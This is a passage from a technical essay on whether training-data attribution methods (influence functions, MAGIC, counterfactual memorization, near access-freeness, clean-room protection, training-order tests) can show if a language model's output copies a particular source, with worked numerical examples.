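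Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy". On this view, a weak correlation with individual retrainings isn't evidence against influence functions, because each retraining is a single draw from a wide distribution. They show on small networks that common attribution methods can accurately predict how removing one example changes that distribution. Averaging over many retrainings should bring the scores and the measured effects closer together if noise is the main problem, but not if the formula estimates a different quantity, as Bae and colleagues argue. Both explanations may be partly right, and the experiments on small networks don't show how much each contributes for a large language model trained for one pass over its data.

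### Errors from the approximations

Deng and colleagues took the seed out of the comparison. They recorded a training run and then replayed it with one example missing from a single step and everything else unchanged. This gave them an exact effect for that run, which they compared with step-by-step estimates. One version of the estimate assumed plain gradient descent, and the other accounted for AdamW, the optimiser that the models had really used. The rank correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates were:

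| Model and data | Learning rate | Estimate for AdamW | Estimate for plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, digits | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Small image network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

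Accounting for the right optimiser improved the estimates in every case, but a correlation of 0.276 for a 1-billion-parameter model is still poor. On the image networks, most of the remaining error came from treating each training step's response as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and accumulates over the steps between the example and the end of training. For examples used very near the end, the corrected estimate ranked those within each step almost perfectly at every learning rate. A novel used early in pretraining would therefore have one of the least reliable scores.

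Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the size of the error for each example without retraining. On the image networks, the estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true error. If the formula works as well for language models, an overseer could use it to decide which low scores to disregard.

### Scores for known grammar and facts

Comparisons with retraining don't tell an overseer what the highest-scoring documents contain. To examine their contents, Sindlinger and colleagues chose a property and trained one model on all the sentences and another on only the sentences without that property. They then took the cases that only the first model got right and checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property.

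The GPT-2-type models were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers studied four grammatical patterns, including one that allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars", and another that allows "I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore". They also studied facts that connect two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. They scored a pool of five million sentences with plain gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC.

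| Property | Highest share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", and word order in questions | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on mixed public text | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar on facts, while plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. These figures come from subtracting each training sentence's score for a wrong version of the test sentence from its score for the right one. The subtraction made little difference for facts and for two of the patterns, but the test depended on it for "anymore" and "himself". An overseer couldn't do the same for a disputed paragraph, which has no wrong version to score.

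For facts, only 19% of K-FAC's top ten results on the Wikipedia model contained both names, and 66% contained just one. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments on scaling every gradient to the same length, which exaggerates the effect of a single name in a very short text.

These sentences aren't necessarily wrong answers. A model may pick the right capital partly because it has seen that city's name very often, and "The boy hurt his knee" may help it learn "The boy hurt himself". The retraining results also suggest that facts have indirect support. In the mixed-text model, the full version had learned about 113 of the 601 facts with enough support in the data. The filtered version failed on 52 of these but still got more than half right, even though the researchers had removed the sentences they found with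 both names. Their filter may have missed some sentences, and a model can sometimes find the answer in a multiple-choice test without knowing the fact. They also used a single seed for each model, so noise may have affected the scores.

Keyword search compares well with influence methods on this kind of task. BM25 found the pattern with "himself" in all ten of its top sentences, because the right and wrong versions differed only in such words. In the same comparison, it did worse than the best influence method on facts, because subtracting the scores left only the name in the answer. The evidence for keyword search is clearer in other studies. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Chang and colleagues found their own method, TrackStar, worse than BM25 at finding text that states a fact. When Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents that supported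 a fact appeared in the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

BM25 finds text that states the fact, so its success doesn't mean that it measures influence better. According to Matlin and colleagues, the high-scoring documents in Chang and colleagues' work often support an answer instead through associations with one name or one relation. An overseer who wants to find the obvious source should therefore run the keyword search as well, although it may miss the source of a disguised copy.

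*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) argues that influence scores for a single output also favour training text with similar wording over text with a similar meaning. The researchers instead traced a direction in the network's internal activity that represents a trait such as "evil". For filtering fine-tuning data that made models behave badly, this worked better than the standard score and took about the same time. To find the source of a plot, the overseer would need a direction that represents the plot, but the experiments covered only general traits.

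### When methods disagree

An overseer could have more confidence in influence scores if different methods agreed about which documents matter. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activity, text embeddings and shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models on each of five datasets and had every method score 1,000 random training documents for each pairing of model and dataset.

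Methods from different families mostly ranked the documents differently, and gradient and embedding methods showed almost no correlation. Even within the gradient family, influence functions and plain gradient similarity produced nearly unrelated rankings, although they represented the documents in similar ways.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used embeddings. They recommend choosing both methods from the same family when a fast method filters documents for a slower one. This counts against using a keyword search to decide which documents get an influence score, as Grosse and colleagues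 did.

The test results may not hold for full pretraining, because the researchers fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Most of the random documents also probably had little to do with a given output, and methods can disagree about the order of a thousand nearly irrelevant documents while still agreeing on an obvious source.

Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim and ignore negative results from the others. Suppose a method from any of the four families has an 80% chance of flagging a true source, and the methods' errors are independent. A developer who tries one method from each family has a 59% chance that at least one clears the output. With twelve independent methods the chance would be 93%, though methods from the same family are unlikely to be independent. The overseer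 can reduce this risk by fixing the method and threshold before anyone sees a score, or by clearing an output only if every family clears it.

### Five copies of a passage

Suppose the training data contains five copies of a passage, and any one of them is enough for the model to reproduce it. Removing one copy changes nothing because four remain, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect of zero, and the five effects sum to zero. But removing all five makes it practically impossible for the model to produce the passage. An overseer who rules out every document with a small effect as a source would rule out all five copies, even if the model reproduced the passage word for word.

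Real training is more gradual, so suppose that with $k$ copies in the data the passage has the log-probability

$$f(k) = -20\,e^{-2k}$$

The model writes the text about once in 500 million attempts with no copies in its training data, and almost every time with five. The influence function takes the slope of this relationship at $k=5$ copies and predicts the same small change for each copy.

| Copies removed | Predicted change in log-probability | Actual change | The passage becomes |
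|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.002 | −0.006 | 0.6% less likely |
| 2 | −0.004 | −0.05 | 5% less likely |
| 3 | −0.005 | −0.37 | 31% less likely |
| 4 | −0.007 | −2.7 | 15 times less likely |
| 5 | −0.009 | −20 | 480 million times less likely |

The scores are low because the model has learned the passage so well. As a token's probability approaches one, the gradient of its log-probability shrinks towards zero, so the training copies of the passage and an output that repeats it all have small gradients. TrackStar might still rank the copies near the top, because it scales all gradients to the same length, but its scores don't measure the size of an effect.

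Adding up individual scores can also overstate the effect of a group. If a model needs both halves of a proof and each half is in a different document, removing either document has the full effect, so the two scores add up to twice the effect of removing both. Matlin and colleagues therefore warn that the scores of single documents don't add up to the effect of a group. Bae and colleagues found that as they removed more examples, the error from using a tangent rose sharply and retraining became more likely to end up at a different solution.

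Matlin and colleagues describe a case in which removing high-scoring documents had little effect. Coalson and colleagues scored the training data of a small model for its influence on toxic output. Dropping the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. One reason may be redundancy, since toxic language occurs in many documents. Another is that the scores covered whole documents, while a few words in each were responsible. When the researchers penalised selected words during training instead, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its earlier level.

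Shapley values, which come from game theory, instead divide credit by averaging a document's effect over every order in which the documents could have been added to the dataset. In the example, only the first copy added makes a big difference, and each of the five is equally likely to be first, so each gets a fifth of the total, or about 4, and all five would stand out. But this requires retraining the model on many different subsets, which Kowal and colleagues say takes too much computation to be practical even for small models.

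The overseer can instead remove all the copies together, including paraphrases, summaries and translations. The experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that deleting only the exact copies wouldn't be enough.

### Exact scores for a single training run

Influence scores can be far more accurate if the overseer holds every random choice in training fixed. In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initial parameters and the order of documents for one particular training run, and vary only how much weight each document gets. Their method works backwards through the run to calculate how the output responds to those document weights, without assuming that training reached a minimum.

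MAGIC was tested by dropping random parts of the training data, retraining, and comparing the results with its predictions. When 1% of the data was dropped, the rank correlation between predictions and results was close to 1, while competing methods often scored below 0.4. MAGIC also predicted the new loss almost exactly for the individual test examples plotted. Its accuracy declined when 20% was dropped, because the model's response to such a large change is no longer close to linear.

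So the poor scores of other methods don't show that attribution in neural networks is hopeless. Holding the run fixed also suits an overseer, since the user's text came from one particular copy of the model. But the result gives little information about what other seeds would have produced, and the overseer needs a complete enough record to replay the run. Sindlinger and colleagues left MAGIC out of their comparison because it scales poorly to many queries. Checking a single disputed paragraph takes only one query, but working back through all of pretraining would presumably take at least as much compute as the original run. MAGIC would also have to use much less memory.

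MAGIC's accuracy also doesn't extend to removing all five copies. Dropping a random 1% of the data removes all five only once in ten billion trials, and dropping 20% removes them about once in 3,000, so the tests almost never included such a case. Even an exact calculation would give each copy a score near zero, because the slope at five copies is that small. To learn what the copies contribute together, the overseer has to remove all five and retrain the model.

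## Comparing the model with one that never saw the source

The most direct way to test whether an output depends on a novel is to train a second model without the novel. The overseer deletes the novel and everything derived from it from the training data, retrains in the same way, and measures how likely the new model is to produce the output. Influence functions only estimate the result of this retraining.

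The comparison depends on the ratio of the probabilities that the two models assign to the exact wording. Either probability means little by itself, because it is tiny for any long text. If each of 500 tokens had a probability of one quarter, the whole text would have a probability of $2^{-1000}$. If the original model assigns the text a probability of $2^{-300}$ and the retrained one $2^{-310}$, the deleted documents made the text about a thousand times as likely.

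If the dispute is over a plot, the overseer could generate 1,000 stories from each model with the same prompt and have readers count the stories that use that plot. If they found it in 30 of the original model's stories and 28 of the retrained model's, that would be good evidence that the model can arrive at the plot without the novel. If the original model still produced 30 but the retrained model produced none, that would be strong evidence that the model can't arrive at it without the novel, or does so only rarely, since a rate of up to about 0.3% is consistent with finding none in 1,000 stories.

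### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this comparison into a measure. Let $A(S)$ be the model that results from training on the documents $S$, and let $M(f,x)$ be the share of tokens in the text $x$ that the model $f$ predicts correctly. Then

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]$$

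or, in words, the average accuracy on $x$ of models that trained on it, minus the average accuracy of models that didn't.

"Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models" trained 400 models for each of three text collections, with about 112 million parameters per model. Each model trained on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so about 100 models saw any given document and about 300 did not. The same 400 models could therefore be used to score every document, as LiRA's reference models are used to test membership. The models went through their data 60 times, so the memorization scores are probably higher than they would be after a single pass.

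One old news bulletin in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning models trained on it correctly predicted 65 more of every 100 tokens than models that weren't. A report about a suspended student scored 0.28. Automatically generated notices about stock options, which exist in many nearly identical versions, scored less than 0.04.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to separate the memorization of rare details from that of common phrases, so the low scores for the notices served their purpose. But the same scores can mislead an overseer into treating such a notice as original when the model is copying a template. As with the five copies of a passage, deleting any one notice from the training data would not expose the copying, because the model could still learn the template from the others.

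The researchers also defined counterfactual influence, which measures how training on $x$ changes the models' accuracy on another text, such as a model's output. This is close to what an overseer wants, but it covers only one document at a time. A model trained on a random quarter of the data has a $0.75^g$ chance of missing all $g$ documents in a related group. For a group of five, about 95 of the 400 models would have trained on none of them. For a group of 20 there would be about one such model, and for a group of 100 almost certainly none.

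Training hundreds of models is also out of reach at the scale of commercial systems, which led Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, to look for a substitute that needs no retraining. They split a training passage into an opening $p$ and an ending $s$, and compute

$$\frac{P(s \mid p)}{\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} P(s \mid q_i)}$$

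where the $q_i$ are $c$ random openings from the training data. An ending such as "United States of America" is fairly likely after many openings, so its ratio is low. To check the ratio against real retraining, they deleted 50 passages one at a time and trained a small model after each deletion. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. In the largest models they studied, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would have counted as memorized were common enough to fail the new test. This could save an overseer from raising the alarm over stock phrases, but it can't clear a disguised copy, whose words don't match the training passage in the first place.

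### Deciding what to delete

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, describes the deletion with a graph that has an arrow from each work to every work that stems from it. With $E$ as the set of arrows, deleting the source $c$ from the data $D$ leaves

$$\text{scrub}(D,c) = (w \in D : (c,w) \notin E)$$

Every work also has an arrow to itself, so the source is removed too. The definition is exact, but someone has to decide which works the arrows connect. Cohen takes the arrows as given by copyright law and doesn't try to compute them.

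*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) describes a case that shows why the arrows matter. The photographer Lynn Goldsmith allowed Andy Warhol to use her portrait of the singer Prince as a reference for one illustration, and he made 16 works from it. A model trained only on Warhol's pictures could reproduce what was original in Goldsmith's photograph. If an overseer deleted only the photograph and retrained, the output would still appear, and the overseer would wrongly conclude that the output did not draw on her work.

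Tracing only the links that copyright recognizes between works wouldn't be enough for an overseer who worries about plots and methods, because copyright doesn't protect ideas. A review that retells a plot in its own words may not infringe copyright, but a model trained on it could still learn the plot. Proofs raise another difficulty. Suppose that several people independently solved the contest problem behind Erdős problem 397 by the same method. Deleting one person's solution and everything that stems from it would test whether the output depends on that person's work. To test whether the model could have found the method by itself, the overseer would have to delete the independent solutions as well.

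Deleting too little training data makes copies look original, but a model retrained after too much deletion is worse at writing in general, which can make original work look copied. In the experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, the strictest deletion removed 31% of the training data. To check for the effect of deleting too much, an overseer could train a third model after deleting the same amount of unrelated text of the same kind instead. If the output becomes just as unlikely under that model, the loss of the source isn't the explanation.

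### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, use the comparison to put a limit on copying in advance. For every protected work $c$, they assume a "safe" model that trained without access to $c$. A model $p$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every prompt $x$, every work $c$ and every output $y$,

$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^{k} \cdot \text{safe}_c(y \mid x)$$

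Adding up this bound over all outputs substantially similar to $c$ shows that the real model is at most $2^k$ times as likely as the safe model to produce one of them. If $k$ is 10 and the safe model produces something similar to the novel with probability $2^{-60}$, the real model does so with probability at most $2^{-50}$, or about once in a quadrillion attempts.

The bound is strong only when the safe model is unlikely to produce the same output itself. The safe model is extremely unlikely to reproduce a long passage word for word by accident, but it might be more likely to produce the same plot. If it would produce the novel's plot once in 4,096 stories ($2^{-12}$), the same $k$ allows the real model to use that plot in a quarter of its stories. If the prompt contains the novel and asks the model to print it, the safe model will print it too, so the bound doesn't limit how often the real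 model does.

Training a separate safe model for every work would take as many training runs as there are works. Vyas and colleagues get by with two. They split the data into two halves, train the models $q_1$ and $q_2$ on them, and combine the two by taking the smaller probability for each output:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\min\{q_1(y \mid x),\ q_2(y \mid x)\}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum of these smaller probabilities, and dividing by it makes them add up to one. Suppose that novel A is in the first half and novel B in the second, and that each model has memorized its novel:

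| Output | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | Smaller of the two | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of novel A | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.00025% |
| Copy of novel B | 0.0001% | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.00025% |
| New story 1 | 30% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| New story 2 | 20% | 30% | 20% | 50% |

Here $Z$ is about 0.4. An output can be at most $1/Z$, or 2.5, times as likely in the combined model as in either half-model, so $k$ is $\log_2 2.5$, or about 1.3. Each half-model copies half the time, but the combined model almost never does.

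The comparison works only if every document containing novel A, or long extracts from it, falls in the same half of the training data. If the text is in both halves, both models may give the copy a probability of 50%, so the smaller of the two is still 50%. Vyas and colleagues recommend removing duplicates or grouping works by content or author so that related texts stay together, though they accept that any grouping will be approximate. If a work can occur in up to $m$ documents, they split the data into $m+1$ parts, so at least one part must lack it.

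They also tried a version that draws outputs from a model trained on all the data and rejects any that are more than $2^k$ times as likely there as in one of the half-models. In a test on small photographs, they added many copies of two images to the training data, and the ordinary model reproduced both. With $k$ set to 500, the filter rejected about 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy. The formal guarantee is much looser than that result, since it allows an accepted image to be $2^{500}$ times as likely as it would be without access to the original. It still excludes verbatim copies if a safe model would produce a particular image with probability around $2^{-7680}$, as they estimate.

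Their text experiment applied the table's method one token at a time. For the larger of the two model sizes, the average bound per token was 7% of the average uncertainty about the next token. As a rough illustration, take a passage that a safe model would write with probability $2^{-1000}$. If 7% holds throughout, $k$ is about 70, and the real model would write the passage with probability at most $2^{-930}$. But $k$ grows with the length of the text, while a plot doesn't become less likely because the story gets longer. If a safe model would produce a plot with probability $2^{-20}$, a $k$ of 70 would give no protection.

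Near access-freeness is a property of a model, and the bound describes what the model will probably do. Suppose a model with the bound of $2^{-50}$ has already produced a story that closely resembles the novel. The resemblance could be a coincidence that the bound allows, but it is far more likely that one of the assumptions failed, for example because a long extract from the novel was in both halves. An overseer can't tell from the bound which happened, and so can't use it to certify the finished story.

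### Objections and a stricter definition

Cohen proves that a near access-free model can leak all its training data to someone who prompts it enough times. For example, if the safe model returns ten random bits for any prompt, each possible answer has probability $2^{-10}$. A model that instead returns the next ten bits of its training data satisfies the definition with $k = 10$, because no answer is more than $2^{10}$ times as likely as under the safe model. Extracting a novel of five million bits this way would take 500,000 prompts.

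Combining two half-models can fail with a single prompt. Suppose $q_1$ has stored novel A and always returns it when a prompt describes its ideas, while $q_2$ would write the same text with probability $2^{-1000}$. The smaller probability is $2^{-1000}$ for novel A and zero for everything else, so dividing by $Z$ raises the probability of novel A to one. The theorem still holds, since $k$ is 1,000 for this prompt, but a user who supplies only the novel's ideas gets its whole text. Cohen constructed these models to break the definition, and thinks near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many natural settings.

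Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked an image model that used the rejection filter, making many attempts and keeping the closest match. According to Cohen, this raised their success rate over a single attempt from 0.40% to 13.64% when the prompt was the image's original caption, and from 8.52% to 77.36% when the prompt was specially optimised. The results are strong but not conclusive evidence against the filter that Vyas and colleagues analysed, because the filter in the attack differed from it.

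Elkin-Koren and colleagues object that the whole approach fails to suppress a work's expression when that expression also appears in other documents, as in the Warhol example. They add that it can also suppress material that copyright lets later authors use, including facts, ideas, works whose protection has expired, and in some cases protected passages, for instance in a parody. If only one half of the data contains a report of an event, taking the smaller probability suppresses a correct answer about it as thoroughly as a copied chapter.

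Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that the problem remains even if the safe model for a work is allowed to learn its facts but not its wording. The final model must also stay close to the safe models for all the other works, and if those never trained on this work, that requirement still keeps the final model from stating the work's facts.

Cohen agrees that no formula can replace copyright law, but calls the claim that anyone proposed this a "straw man". A condition meant to be sufficient for preventing copying still works if it is too strict, but not if it is too lenient. That seems right for certificates too, since failing to certify an original story does less harm than certifying a copy. Vyas and colleagues say their method can't guarantee the absence of infringement in all settings.

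Cohen concedes another objection, by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann. They point out that a defendant who copied a work isn't excused just because they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen therefore accepts that near access-freeness fails as the legal defence its inventors intended, and that any protection comes from making similar outputs unlikely.

Cohen's own definition, clean-room protection, covers everything a user does with the model, including asking many times and describing a work's ideas. The name comes from reverse engineering, where a clean-room team receives a description of what a product does but never the product itself. A user is $\beta$-blameless if, for every work $c$, they would have a probability of at most $\beta$ of producing something similar to $c$ (or to a protected work from which nothing in the data is derived) when using a model trained on $\text{scrub}(D,c)$.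 A training method gives clean-room protection if every $\beta$-blameless user copies with probability at most $\kappa$ when using the real model.

One way to get this protection is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that including any one document multiplies the probability of any result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. Cohen proves that it works for

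$$\kappa \ge (e^{\varepsilon} N + 1)\,\beta + N\delta$$

where $N$ is the number of protected works from which something in the data stems. The proof requires a "golden" dataset, in which at most one document stems from any protected work.

With $\varepsilon = 5$, $N = 200{,}000$, a negligible $\delta$ and a very careful user with $\beta = 10^{-9}$, the bound is about 3%. With $\beta = 10^{-6}$, it exceeds 100% and is useless. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a $\beta$ around these two values. For one named novel, the proof doesn't need the factor $N$, and the bound for the user with $\beta = 10^{-9}$ falls to $e^5 \times 10^{-9}$, or about one in seven million.

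Cohen thinks that a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that one large enough for pretraining is "hopeless". The protection might therefore suit fine-tuning, but the underlying pretrained model would lack it. Cohen considers blamelessness the greater challenge because nobody, not even the user, can check it. Cohen also admits to having no good argument that people can avoid being unduly influenced by works they know.

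### Tests based on training order

An overseer can get an exact error rate without knowing anything about the sources if the developer shuffled the training data. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) build on the observation that models memorize recent training text slightly better than older text. A model's loss on its training texts is therefore weakly correlated with their order in training. If the loss of somebody else's model correlates with the same order, that model probably descends from the same training run.

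To test this, they compute how likely the suspect model finds each training text, and how strongly this correlates with the text's position in the training order. Call the result $\phi$. They then imagine shuffling the positions at random $m$ times and computing $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_m$ in the same way. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{j : \phi_j \ge \phi\}}{m+1}$$

If the suspect model is independent of the training run, the real order is one more random shuffle, and its $\phi$ is equally likely to have any rank. With 999 shuffles, the real order would rank first by chance once in 1,000 times. This holds whatever the texts contain, so the differences in dates and vocabulary that made the results of early membership tests misleading can't cause false alarms. In practice, Kuditipudi and colleagues calculate the p-value with a known formula for rank correlations instead of shuffling.

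They tested more than 40 models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, that others had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models. The p-value was at most about $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases. Three of the Pythia models that came closest to escaping detection had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also revealed an apparent error in the documentation of one Pythia model. It was listed as trained on deduplicated data but matched the order of the original data, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$. If the documentation is wrong, anyone who used it to choose members and non-members for this model compared the wrong texts.

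A second group of tests needs only a text. In one version, the overseer repeats the last part of the training run several times with the data in a new order, then checks whether the original model gives the text an unusually high probability compared with the retrained copies. With very small models trained on children's stories, repeating the last 2% of training was enough to get p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens. These p-values are approximate, because exact ones would require many more retrained copies. Another version looks for phrases that the text shares with successive batches of training data, which requires no retraining but at least several hundred thousand tokens.

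These tests check whether a story came from a particular training run, but the overseer wants to know whether it copies the novel. A story that copies the novel and one that doesn't can both get a low p-value, because both come from the same training run. The tests could help when the suspected source is another company's model.

Applying the idea to one novel would probably fail for lack of data. A 100,000-token novel yields only about 195 training sequences. Even if these are scattered through the training order, chance alone produces correlations of about ±0.07 in a sample that small. The real correlations were mostly between 0.001 and 0.1, and detecting one of 0.01 at three standard errors takes about 90,000 sequences.

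A high p-value doesn't prove independence either. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the retraining test on larger OLMo 2 models, using two existing checkpoints with differently shuffled data for comparison. With 640 tokens of text known to come from the model under test, the median p-value was 0.006 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for the 7-billion one. But in a quarter of the trials, the p-value was above 0.14 for the smaller model and 0.06 for the larger. The phrase test did worse when it used only the first 100,000 training steps of a 7-billion-parameter Pythia model and text from the end of its training, at step 143,000. Even with 19.2 million tokens, the median p-value was 0.29.

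### Showing that an effect is close to zero

A low p-value is evidence against independence, so a test to certify independence has to start from the opposite assumption, that the source raised the output's probability by at least some margin. The output passes only if the measurements make that implausible. Medical researchers use the same logic, called equivalence testing, to show that a generic drug works like the original.

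Suppose that the output's log-probability varies between training runs with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.5, and that the overseer will tolerate a source that less than doubled its probability. The margin $d$ is then $\ln 2$, or 0.69. To wrongly clear a source at the margin at most 5% of the time, and to clear a source with no effect 90% of the time, the overseer needs about

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{d^2} \approx 9$$

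models trained with the source and nine trained without it. For a margin of 10% instead of a doubling, $n$ rises to about 470. No number of runs brings the margin to zero.

The overseer would have to set the margin and the list of deletions before seeing any results. The overseer would also have to check that the test can find a real source. For instance, they could write a new story, add it to the training data along with a few summaries and paraphrases, get the model to produce disguised copies of it, and confirm that the test does not clear them. Without this check, an effect near zero might only mean that the deletion missed the documents that mattered.

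The table compares the training cost for one named source with the cost for many, counting one full training run as 1:

| Method | Full training runs | What it covers | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models with the source, nine without | 18 | One named novel | The list of derived texts is complete |
| The same for each of a million books | About 9 million | All the books | There is a complete list for every book |
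| 400 models on random quarters of the data | 100 | Every document separately | No other document can take its place |
| Two models on separate halves | 1 | Every source at once | Each source and its derivatives are in one half |

The second row also needs more than nine runs per book. If an original story has a 90% chance of being cleared for each book, it will fail by chance for about 100,000 of the million. If those failures are independent, giving the story a 90% chance of being cleared for every book would take about 49 runs per book.

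Using two half-models is by far the least demanding option, and it doesn't require anyone to name a source. But it relies on the assumption about the halves, which is least plausible for famous works. If a novel appears in 1,000 documents that no one has managed to group together, the training data would have to be split into 1,001 parts. Each model would then train on about a thousandth of the data, and would probably write too badly to show what the full model could have produced on its own.
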